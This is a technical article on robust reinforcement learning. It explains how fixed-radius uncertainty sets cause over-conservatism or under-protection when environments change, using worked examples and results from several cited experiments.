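# Excessive caution in robust reinforcement learning when the environment changes and the uncertainty set does not

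## Planning for the worst case in an environment that may change

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns how to act in an environment from repeated trials and the rewards that follow. Robust reinforcement learning prepares for a mismatch between the environment in training and the environment in use. It seeks the behaviour with the best worst-case result over a set of possible environments, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the behaviour that does best in one estimated environment. The size of that set usually stays the same for as long as the program runs, but the environment often changes. It may stay the same for months, change within a day and then stay the same again.

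### A Markov decision process with three states

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed around 1950 for tasks such as managing inventories. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes, uses a small example, illustrated here with a delivery van. The van starts at a depot and can leave over the east bridge or the west bridge. On any trip, one bridge is clear and the other is busy. Let $p$ be the probability that the east bridge is clear, so the west bridge is clear with probability $1-p$. If the van takes the clear bridge, it reaches the state "on time" and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, it reaches the state "late" and earns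 0. From either state, it returns to the depot. The transition kernel therefore depends only on $p$.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may look only at the current state or also at what happened earlier, and it may choose at random. To compare policies one needs a single figure, usually the expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

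Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the kernel and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is a policy's expected return from that state.

The van can earn a reward only at every second step, so a policy that arrives on time with probability $g$ has a return of $g\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.8$, always driving east is worth about 3.79 and always driving west about 0.95. Planning is easy when $p$ is known, and the same is true for any known kernel. Some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, and dynamic programming finds one by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

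### From one kernel to a set of kernels

In practice the planner has to estimate $p$, either by counting past trips or by using a simulator, and ordinary planning then treats the estimate as the truth. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objected that practitioners ignored the statistical error in such estimates even though the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to it. Searching for the best policy makes the problem worse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review of the field, connect this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the policy that looks best among many is likely to be one whose value is overestimated, so the planner should expect it to perform worse on average than estimated. In a sequential problem, the same error also affects every later step. If the estimate comes from a simulator with the wrong friction or traffic pattern,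 running the simulator for longer doesn't correct the error.

The robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of kernels against which the planner wants protection. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

For each policy, the inner minimisation finds the kernel in the set that gives the lowest return. The outer maximisation picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest, called a robust policy. Researchers often describe the calculation as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary, "nature", answers with the most harmful kernel. Nature is only a device for computing a guarantee that, if the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the robust policy's return cannot fall below the max-min value.

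Ou and Bi trace the idea back to the 1970s. Early authors mostly described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities, which required heavy computation and often produced very pessimistic policies. The modern form comes from two independent lines of work that reached journals in 2005. One is Iyengar (2005), the published version of the report. The other is by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* is the short conference version of their paper. All three researchers built the uncertainty set from the statistics of estimation and found that worst-case dynamic programming then takes little more computing time than the ordinary kind.

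Distributionally robust reinforcement learning applies this objective to a learner that has only samples from the kernel, either logged transitions or simulator runs. Each row of a kernel is a probability distribution over next states, hence the name. An ordinary learner uses the samples to estimate the average value of the next state, while a distributionally robust learner has to estimate the lowest average that any distribution in the set would produce. To do this, *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) estimates the worst kernel, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on next states drawn from it.

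Many papers write "ambiguity set" where others write "uncertainty set". Ou and Bi reserve "ambiguity set" for a slightly different object, a set of distributions over kernels. But under the usual assumptions only the average kernel affects the return, and Grand-Clément shows that the problem then reduces to a robust MDP of the kind above.

### Centre, radius and shape

Most uncertainty sets are centred on a nominal model, which is the planner's best single estimate of the kernel. The radius $\rho$ is the largest distance from the nominal model that the set allows. If the van's planner estimates $p$ at 0.8 and chooses $\rho=0.1$, the set contains every $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9.

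With more states one needs a way to measure the distance between two distributions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the $L_p$ norms, a family that includes the sum of absolute differences. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it connects the radius to the amount of data. Suppose the data contain $n$ observations of some state and action, and the planner wants the set to contain the true next-state distribution with probability $\omega$. For large samples, Iyengar arrives at the radius

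$$\rho=\frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $F^{-1}_{|S|-1}$ gives the quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with $|S|-1$ degrees of freedom. For three possible next states and $\omega=0.95$ the quantile is 5.99. The radius is then about 0.03 after 100 observations and 0.0003 after 10,000.

Grand-Clément points out that the robust policy for such a set earns at least its computed worst-case return with a probability no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true kernel. This guarantee assumes that the true kernel is fixed. When the kernel changes, the more useful quantity is coverage, the share of time steps at which the true kernel lies inside the set.

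The shape of the set matters as well as its size. For convex sets in general, even finding the worst kernel for a given policy is NP-hard, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* recalls, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. The usual way out is rectangularity, the assumption that nature chooses its worst case separately for each state, or separately for each pair of state and action. In the second case the set is a product of smaller sets,

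$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{U}_{s,a},$$

and the planner can solve many small problems in place of one large one.

The van example shows how this convenience can lead to excessive caution. Suppose $p$ can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. A driver who tosses a fair coin at the depot arrives on time half the time, whatever $p$ is, because the odds of the two bridges always add up to one. If nature can choose $p$ separately for each action, it can pair the worst odds for the east bridge (0.2) with the worst odds for the west bridge (0). The original problem ruled out this combination, and allowing it lowers the best guarantee from 0.5 to 0.2. The same thing happens across states. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) calls rectangular sets "quite conservative" because they leave no room for relations between the probabilities in different states. For example, a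 rectangular set treats a storm that slows every road a little as an independent worst case on each road.

### Errors that more data cure, and errors that they do not

The radius formula has $n$ in the denominator, so the set shrinks as data accumulate. Iyengar explicitly states the condition for this, which is that the underlying process is stationary, meaning that its kernel stays the same throughout. Under that condition, the gap between the estimated and true kernels comes from limited data, and collecting more data closes it.

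Suppose instead that the van makes 1,000 trips with $p=0.8$, roadworks then move from one bridge to the other, and it makes 1,000 more with $p=0.2$. The pooled estimate is about 0.5, with a standard 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.52. This narrow interval contains neither of the true values, and another 2,000 trips split the same way would make it narrower. Recent observations can help, but adding more old ones cannot.

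An environment is non-stationary if its kernel or rewards change over time. The kernel may drift, moving a little at each step until the small changes add up, as when traffic builds over a season. The environment may also jump between regimes, which are periods of constant dynamics. The moment one regime replaces another is a change point. Under slow drift, last week's estimate is still roughly right, so the uncertainty set needs only a modest margin around it. After a jump, the estimate may be wrong by any amount, and at first the planner has almost no data from the new regime to correct it.

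### Two meanings of "static"

Anyone who looks in this literature for work on changing environments soon meets the word "static", which has two unrelated meanings.

A static uncertainty set keeps the same radius and shape at every time step. Ou and Bi use "static" in this sense when they describe the "static form" of rectangularity, in which the sets have no time index.

Robust models also differ in how much freedom nature has within the uncertainty set. In Iyengar's "static model", nature picks one kernel permanently, and the planner does not know which. In the "dynamic model", nature may pick a new kernel each time the same state and action recur. Nilim and El Ghaoui make the same distinction between "stationary" and "time-varying" uncertainty. Li and Shapiro (2023) add "static" and "game" formulations, which also concern how the planner and nature play against each other. Clearer names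 for Iyengar's two models are fixed-kernel adversary and time-varying adversary.

Which adversary is more realistic depends on how quickly the environment changes compared with how soon the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar gives the example of routing through a network with uncertain delays. A car takes so long to return to the same junction that conditions may well have changed, so a time-varying adversary is reasonable. A data packet returns to a node so quickly that the delays probably haven't changed, so a fixed kernel fits better. Experience is also more useful when the kernel is fixed. The van's driver can then learn in a few trips which bridge tends to be clear, whereas a time-varying adversary can make that knowledge useless by the next trip.

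A time-varying adversary does not make the uncertainty set adaptive. In the time-varying models that Grand-Clément presents, the kernel may change at every step but must stay inside the same set. Iyengar allows a different set at each step when the horizon is finite, but the planner must specify every set in advance. The infinite-horizon version uses the same set at every step.

Nilim and El Ghaoui acknowledge a compromise: they size the uncertainty set as if the transition kernel were constant, but solve the game as if it could change at every step. Assuming a fixed kernel makes it much easier to derive a statistically sound set, but the resulting game seems hard to solve. Letting the kernel vary over time makes the game easy to solve, but then it is unclear what a meaningful set would be. Their approach gives a valid bound for the constant case, but the set's radius reflects only sampling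 error, and nothing in the construction measures how far the environment might move.

### One radius, two kinds of period

In the van example, suppose again that the estimate is 0.8 and the policy looks only at the current state. The robust policy drives east every time if the radius is below 0.3 and tosses the coin if it is larger. During a stable period with $p=0.8$, the van arrives on time on 80 per cent of trips with the small radius and only 50 per cent with the large one. The 30-point difference is over-conservatism, the return given up because the set contains kernels that cannot occur at present. When the roadworks move and $p$ falls to 0.2, the coin toss still achieves 50 per cent, but the small-radius policy achieves only 20 per cent, even though a radius of 0.1 had guaranteed 70. This is under-protection, the loss suffered because the true kernel lies outside the set. Dynamic regret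 is the return lost relative to a planner who always knows the current $p$, and who would therefore switch bridges on the day of the change and stay at 80 per cent throughout. Measured in on-time trips, the coin toss loses 30 points both before and after the change, while the small-radius policy loses nothing before it and 60 points after it. A static uncertainty set cannot suit both periods, because a set large enough for the time just after a change is too large for the stable period.

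## What a fixed radius costs

The coin-tossing van loses only 30 points of punctuality because every trip starts afresh from the depot. In many problems, though, the effects of one step persist, as when a robot falls and stays down or a tumour becomes permanently resistant to a drug. A robust planner then subtracts a safety margin at every step, and the margins accumulate. In the experiments below, this reduces the return by between about 3 and 70 per cent.

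### One robust Bellman update

The worst-case version of a dynamic programming update is the robust Bellman operator, a standard tool in textbook treatments such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Under rectangularity, with a separate set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ for each state and action, it is

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

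A walking robot's next state can be steady, stumbling or fallen, with current value estimates of 10, 6 and 0. A long stride earns a reward of 1, and the nominal model gives the three next states probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the average next value is 8.2. An ordinary update discounts this average by $\gamma=0.99$ and adds the reward, which gives $1 + 0.99 \times 8.2 \approx 9.12$.

The robust update first finds the distribution in the set that has the lowest average. If the set allows a tenth of the probability to move from any state to any other, the most harmful move is from steady to fallen, which lowers the average to 7.2 and the value of the stride to 8.13. The planner does the same for every other action, keeps the best result as the new estimate for this state, then moves to the next state. Repeated sweeps converge because each one multiplies the largest remaining error by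 at most $\gamma$.

A lower value doesn't necessarily change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot can also take a short stride, which earns 0.5 and leads to steady with probability 0.6 and stumbling with probability 0.4. Under ordinary planning, the short stride is worth 8.82, less than the long stride. If nature may send the robot to any state, both strides lose the same amount of value, so the robot still chooses the long one. But if nature is limited to outcomes that are possible under the nominal model, the short stride cannot end in a fall. Its robust value is then 8.42, compared with 8.13 for the long stride, so the robot switches to the short one. Robustness reduces the return under a correct nominal model only in this second case.

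### What each kind of set subtracts

The example used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Its worst case has a simple form:

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[V]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V]-\rho\,(\max V-\min V).$$

Here $p_0$ is the nominal distribution. The formula holds if the best next state has probability at least $\rho$. Otherwise, nature removes all of that state's probability and then takes probability from the second-best state.

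The chi-squared distance, $\sum (p-p_0)^2/p_0$, makes large relative changes to rare outcomes expensive. At small radii the worst-case average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(V)},$$

so the penalty grows with the variance of the next value. An action with a predictable outcome loses little, even if disaster is conceivable.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case comes from a dual problem, an equivalent maximisation over a single number $\beta$:

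$$\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\rho\Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts weight smoothly towards bad outcomes. At small radii $\rho$, the penalty is close to $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$. With a hundred times more data, Iyengar's formula gives a radius a hundred times smaller, but the penalty shrinks only tenfold because it scales with the square root of the radius.

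The dual also makes learning possible, because it needs only averages under the nominal kernel, which a learner can estimate from its samples. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, use a version that covers a whole family of distances, the $\phi$-divergences, of which the three above are members:

$$\max_{\lambda>0,\ \nu}\Big\{\nu-\lambda\rho-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\phi^{*}\big((\nu-V)/\lambda\big)\big]\Big\},$$

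where $\phi^{*}$ is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the distance. Solving this separately for every state and action would be slow in a large problem, so they train one function, such as a neural network, to output both numbers for any state and action.

Wasserstein sets add a notion of distance between the states themselves. Moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance $d$ it travels, and the total may not exceed $\rho$. The dual is

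$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_0}\big[\min_x\big(V(x)+\lambda\,d(s',x)\big)\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

If stumbling is one unit from both steady and fallen, moving probability from stumbling to fallen does the most damage per unit of distance. The table shows the long stride under all four uncertainty sets, with rounded probabilities.

| Set | Radius | Steady | Stumbling | Fallen | Average next value |
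|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.20 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.20 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 7.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 7.12 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7.60 |

A radius therefore means little unless the distance measure is specified. The measure also determines which next states the set can include. Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets exclude any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model, however large the radius. Ghosh and colleagues impose the same restriction on total variation sets, because an agent that learns only from the nominal environment never sees such states and can't learn their value. If the environment changes and makes such a state possible, enlarging one of these sets makes the agent more cautious without protecting it against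 that state.

### How the discount factor compounds the margin

The effect of repetition is easiest to see with one state that pays 1 per step. Under the nominal model the agent stays there forever. The adversary may add a probability $\rho$ of falling, at each step, into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which is worth 0. The robust value solves $V=1+\gamma(1-\rho)V$, so

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

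At $\gamma=0.99$, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.01 cuts the value of the state by about half, from 100 to about 50, and raising it to 0.05 cuts the value to about 17.

The planner behaves as if the discount factor were $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$. The share of the original value that survives is

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)},$$

so what counts is the radius multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A radius of 0.05 leaves 69 per cent of the value at $\gamma=0.9$, 17 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$ and 2 per cent at $\gamma=0.999$. A radius that seems modest for a short task can overwhelm a long one.

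Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version for Kullback–Leibler sets. For a fixed policy, the robust value falls with the radius at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\rho}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^{*}],$$

where $\beta^{*}$ is the best $\beta$ in the dual above and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets under the worst kernel. The multiplier $\beta^{*}$ is the price of a little more radius at one step, and the fraction adds up that price over the future. A longer horizon often raises the cost twice over, since it also widens the gap between good and bad states and with it the price at each step. In the absorbing-state example, where the corresponding price is the full value of the state, the first thousandth of radius already takes 9 of the 100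 units.

These are losses in the guaranteed value. Whether the agent also collects less reward depends on its alternatives. If the rewarding state offers only one action, the agent keeps collecting 1 per step and the pessimism is harmless. But suppose it can also choose a safe option with a constant reward forever, which the adversary cannot affect. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.05$, the robust planner chooses that option once its reward exceeds about 0.17 per step. If the danger isn't real, the planner can lose up to about 83 per cent of the return.

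The shortened horizon has one benefit, which is that learning can require fewer samples. With total variation sets, the sample requirement that Ghosh and colleagues derive contains the factor $\min\{H,1/\rho\}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Once the radius $\rho$ exceeds $1/H$, increasing it lowers this factor.

### Two studies that found a low price

The strongest recent evidence that policies can be made robust with little loss of performance comes from simulated cancer treatment. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies that decide each month whether a prostate cancer patient should receive the drug abiraterone. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition, so well-timed breaks can delay progression.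 The reward is 1 for each month before progression, up to 65 months, and 0 afterwards. This is the same absorbing-state problem as before, but with a time limit instead of a discount factor.

The uncertainty set consists of 32 variants of the tumour model, which differ in how fast the cells grow and how strongly they compete. The radius is the expected share of months in which the adversary picks the variant. In the remaining months the simulator draws one at random. The table gives the average number of months before progression for 1,000 virtual patients.

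| Test condition | No robust training | Training radius 0.1 | Training radius 0.25 | Training radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.77 | 48.45 |
| Random variant each month | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.31 | 53.07 |
| Adversary picks in 25% of months | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.57 | 46.50 |
| Adversary picks in 50% of months | 30.98 | 37.88 | 38.44 | 39.72 |
| Adversary picks every month | 17.46 | 23.38 | 23.26 | 25.08 |

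In the nominal model, the robust policies lose between 1.58 and 2.22 months, or 3 to 4 per cent, which Xie and colleagues call "almost no price". Raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 causes no measurable further loss in the nominal model and gains 1.7 months against the strongest adversary.

The design helps to explain this, because the adversary can only choose among moderately different tumours. Unlike the adversary in the absorbing-state example, it cannot make a stable patient progress at will. The policy also receives a new blood test every month and can respond to it. Much of the benefit may come from training on varied tumours rather than from pessimism, since the robust policies lead by more than 7 months even when the variants are random and no adversary is present. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on random variants alone, which would have separated the two effects. On 32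 variants not used in training, the best robust policy's lead against the strongest adversary shrinks from 7.6 months to 2.7.

In the same simulator, training for robustness to measurement error, with random errors of about 20 per cent in the blood marker, loses 4.4 months when the marker is accurate. This is more than twice the loss from robustness to the set of tumour models, so the smaller loss is specific to that set.

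Ghosh and colleagues tested several radii in a small game for four agents. Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action, and the more agents choose the risky one, the more likely they all are to land in a trap. If all four choose it, the probability of the trap is 0.6 in the nominal game and 1 under the largest shift in this ablation. Without robust training, the average return was 0.366 in the nominal game and 0.037 after the shift. Training with a total variation radius of 0.1 gave 0.349 and 0.214, and a radius of 0.3 gave 0.336 and 0.262. Increasing the radius beyond 0.2 barely changed the returns in either condition.

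An 8 per cent loss came with a sevenfold improvement under a severe shift. Robustness was not worthwhile for small shifts. In a companion experiment, the policy with radius 0.3 overtook the ordinary one only once the shift reached about 0.1. The averages are noisy, since each comes from three training runs with 50 test episodes per run. Each episode also lasts only two steps, with a single choice at the start, so the margin has no time to compound. The flat results between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore give no reason to expect the same in a task with a thousand steps.

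### Where a fixed radius becomes expensive

Simulated walking robots are such a task, and there Satheesh and colleagues found much larger losses. They compared ordinary training, robust training with a fixed, high Kullback–Leibler radius, and their own method, which raises the radius gradually. At the start of each test episode the simulator rescaled the physical parameters at random, by up to 10 per cent in the mildest condition and up to 50 per cent in the harshest. These are the average returns for three of the four robots, all trained with the same base algorithm:

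| Robot | Change in physics | Ordinary training | Fixed high radius | Rising radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | up to 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d | up to 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper | up to 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper | up to 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| HalfCheetah | up to 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah | up to 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |

On Walker2d, the fixed radius reduces the return by 71 per cent under mild changes and by about half under the harshest ones, where caution should help. The cause seems to be as much a failure to learn as excessive caution. A large radius lowers all value estimates and squeezes them together, so an agent early in training gets little signal about which actions are better. On HalfCheetah, the fixed radius did about as well as ordinary training, although the results varied widely between runs.

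Two other experiments found that increasing the radius eventually stops helping. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Hopper robot with an altered torso mass became more robust as the radius grew, kept its gains between 0.045 and 0.075, and did worse again at 0.12. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) compares total variation radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under disturbed actions, forces and pole lengths. The smallest radius gave too little protection, and the gains levelled off between 0.4 and 0.6. Using a larger neural network to solve the dual problem also raised the return by roughly 100 to 250 per cent when the pole length changed. Some of the performance loss that seems to come from the radius may therefore come from error in computing the worst case.

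The experiments and the arithmetic suggest that a fixed radius does little harm if the set contains only plausible variations, the agent can recover from a bad step, and the cautious policy earns nearly as much reward as the bold one. A planner can then choose a generous radius and leave it alone. The same radius does much more harm when the task is long, the set allows an irreversible disaster at every step, and safety requires giving up most of the reward. Training difficulties can reduce performance further, even when the robust policy would be good.

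The broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), leaves the question of the radius open. It tested 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms under 220 altered conditions, grouped into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the levels run from a 10 per cent change in gravity, body shape or motor strength to a 40 per cent change. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert, the robust algorithms led the ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the harshest. Robust training as a whole evidently doesn't hurt performance under mild changes, and its advantage shrinks as the changes become more severe.

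That narrowing would be expected if the sets are too small for the largest changes. One of the algorithms trains walking robots on physical parameters within 10 per cent of nominal but is tested on changes of up to 40 per cent. However, all the scores also fall as conditions worsen, which leaves less room for any gap. Chen and colleagues compared methods and did not vary the radius. The only offline algorithm with an explicit total variation set uses a radius of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task, and the comparison includes no non-robust version that would show how much the radius lowers its scores. A separate set of tests, in which the policies are not updated, includes a few changes during an episode, such as motors that lose a fifth of their strength over 1,000 steps.

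### Raising the radius during training

The rising radius in the table above comes from what Satheesh and colleagues call a self-paced curriculum. Training starts with a small uncertainty set and enlarges it as the agent becomes able to cope. After each round of training, the radius changes according to

$$\rho_{k+1}=\rho_k-\eta\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{\beta}_k+2\alpha\,(\rho_k-\rho_{\text{target}})\Big),$$

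where $\eta$ is a step size, $\alpha$ sets the pace and $\bar{\beta}_k$ is the average multiplier on recent training data. The second term pulls the radius up towards a target fixed in advance. The first term holds it back as long as extra radius is expensive for the current policy. An agent whose value would collapse under a wider set gets more time at the present one.

Across all tests, Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 per cent in return over ordinary training and over fixed or simpler schedules. Part of this may come from less robustness rather than better learning. The rule comes to rest where its two terms cancel, which is below the target whenever the multiplier is positive:

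$$\rho=\rho_{\text{target}}-\frac{\gamma\,\bar{\beta}}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The curriculum can therefore finish with a smaller set than the fixed-radius method it outperforms.

In this method, the radius changes during training based only on the agent's progress and the preset target, not on changes in the environment. The nominal environment stays the same throughout training, and no term compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. After training, the policy is frozen and tested under altered physics without further adjustment.

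Leaving the rule on after deployment would not fix this. Suppose the ground becomes slippery, making the next state harder to predict. For a given radius, a wider spread of next values raises the multiplier, and a higher multiplier lowers the radius. The uncertainty set could then shrink just after a change, when the agent most needs a larger one.

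## Why a fixed set treats every step as a possible change

A radius limits how bad a single step can be, but not how many bad steps there are. In the absorbing-state example at $\gamma=0.99$, a danger of 0.05 at every step cut the value of the rewarding state from 100 to about 17. Suppose instead that the danger lasts for ten steps and then disappears. With $q=\gamma(1-\rho)=0.9405$, the value is

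$$\sum_{t=0}^{9}q^{t}+100\,q^{10}\approx 7.7+54.1\approx 62.$$

The agent has a 60 per cent chance of getting through the ten steps, and after that it collects the full reward forever.

The difference can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent can switch permanently to a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, which is worth 50. It should switch if the danger never ends and stay if the danger lasts ten steps. If the danger lasts ten steps and the agent can also switch back, the best plan is to take the safe option for those ten steps and then return, which is worth about 95. A planner with a static uncertainty set never finds this plan, because a set that allows the danger at one step allows it at every step.

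### What nature knows when it chooses

A time-varying adversary can base its choice of the next kernel on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément separates three versions, in which the adversary chooses after seeing both the current state and the agent's action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. Giving the adversary more information can hurt the agent but never help it.

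In the van example with $p$ between 0.2 and 1, a nature that sees which bridge the van is heading for can give each bridge its worst odds, as under rectangularity over state-action pairs, so the best guarantee is again 20 per cent. If nature sees only that the van is at the depot, it has to fix $p$ before the driver tosses the coin, so the coin toss still guarantees 50 per cent. The guarantee is also 50 per cent if nature has to choose before it knows where the van is, since $p$ matters only at the depot.

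Ordinary traffic doesn't react to one van, so modeling it as an adversary that sees the van's action is too pessimistic. That model suits a competitor who sees an order before setting a price.

### Why links between states disappear

A transition kernel is a table, and each step uses only one of its rows. Suppose the van's route has two junctions and the uncertainty set contains two kernels. In one kernel, the first junction is jammed and the second is clear; the other is the reverse. If the kernel is fixed, the van meets only one jam per journey. But if nature can choose a new kernel at every step based on the van's location, it can jam the first junction while the van is there and the second when the van arrives. The van then meets two jams in one journey, even though neither kernel has both junctions jammed.

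Grand-Clément proves that if nature sees the state and the action, any uncertainty set is equivalent to the smallest set that contains it and is a product over state-action pairs. If nature sees only the state, the equivalent set is a product over states. So even if a planner describes how a storm affects all roads together, once nature can choose afresh in each state, the policy will be as cautious as if the planner had started with a rectangular set.

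### Why memory stops paying

Grand-Clément's main theorems show that, for these two versions of nature, some stationary policy is optimal as long as the set is closed and bounded. Such a policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory. The planner can find one by supposing that nature picks a single kernel from the enlarged rectangular set and keeps it forever, then choosing the stationary policy with the best worst-case performance.

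The proof starts with nature's problem once the agent has fixed a stationary policy. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the permitted rows and whose reward is the agent's loss. Ordinary MDPs have memoryless optimal policies, so nature can maximize the agent's loss by using the same row every time the same situation occurs.

Earlier events don't restrict what nature may do next. Nature knows the agent's policy, and therefore the probability of each action, even when it can't see the action itself. After any history, it can choose a row that keeps the agent's expected reward plus discounted robust value at or below the current state's robust value. The agent can't raise that limit by remembering the past, so "there is no value in learning with history-dependent policies", as Grand-Clément puts it.

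So the environment never changes in the worst case for the optimal policy. But because it could change, experience cannot improve the guarantee.

### One guess, or a coin toss on every trip

The loss is easiest to see when the van's planner considers only two possibilities, $p=1$ and $p=0$. One bridge is always clear and the other always busy, but the driver doesn't know which. If the kernel is fixed, the driver tosses a coin on the first trip and learns the answer on arrival. If the van was on time, it keeps to the same bridge; if it was late, it switches. Only the first trip is ever a gamble, so the return is

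$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma^{2}}{1-\gamma^{2}}\right).$$

Against a time-varying adversary that sees only the state, this reasoning fails. On each trip, nature knows the probability $x$ that the driver will go east. It makes the west bridge the clear one if $x$ is above one half, and the east bridge if $x$ is below. The van is then on time with probability $\min\{x,1-x\}$, which is never more than one half. The driver can do no better than toss a coin on every trip, for a return of

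$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^{2}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the two returns are about 4.29 and 2.37. A driver who knew from the start which bridge was clear would earn 4.74. Not knowing a fixed kernel therefore lowers the return by 0.45, all of it on the first trip, while guarding against a kernel that may change at any time halves the return.

Most real environments lie between these cases. The table compares the driver who always tosses a coin with one who tosses it once and then switches bridges after every late arrival. The returns are calculated by extending Grand-Clément's example, at $\gamma=0.9$, to other values of $p$ and other patterns of change.

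| Environment | Coin toss on every trip | Switch after each late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One bridge always clear | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| East bridge clear on 80% of trips | 2.37 | 3.06 |
| Each bridge clear on 50% of trips | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Clear bridge changes once, before the second trip | 2.37 | 3.56 |
| Nature always blocks the driver's next choice | 2.37 | 0.45 |

After a single change, the second driver is late at most once. The coin-tosser does better only in the last row, where the traffic on every trip is set against the driver's expected choice. A static uncertainty set with a time-varying adversary includes that case, so the robust policy is to toss a coin.

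### The role of convexity

The gap between 4.29 and 2.37 depends on the set containing only $p=0$ and $p=1$, because the driver can then identify any fixed choice by nature after one trip. If the set contains every $p$ from 0 to 1, nature can fix $p=0.5$, where the bridges are equally good and the driver has nothing to learn. The best guarantee is then 2.37 even against a fixed kernel.

When nature's choice can depend only on the state, the theorem requires the enlarged set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The stationary policy is then also optimal against a fixed kernel, even when the agent may use memory. If the set isn't convex, a policy with memory may do better against a fixed kernel, as in the two-bridge example. When nature's choice can also depend on the action, the result holds without convexity.

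Most uncertainty sets that researchers build from a nominal model and a radius are convex. If a convex set is also rectangular, the best guaranteed return is the same whether the adversary fixes the kernel or changes it over time. Preparing for constant change can still lower the return when the kernel is fixed, as the table shows. If nature can fix any $p$ from 0 to 1, both drivers guarantee 2.37, but the one who switches earns more at every value except $p=0.5$. The robust objective measures only the return under the worst kernel, so the two drivers score the same. If nature can also change $p$ at any time, the coin scores strictly higher.

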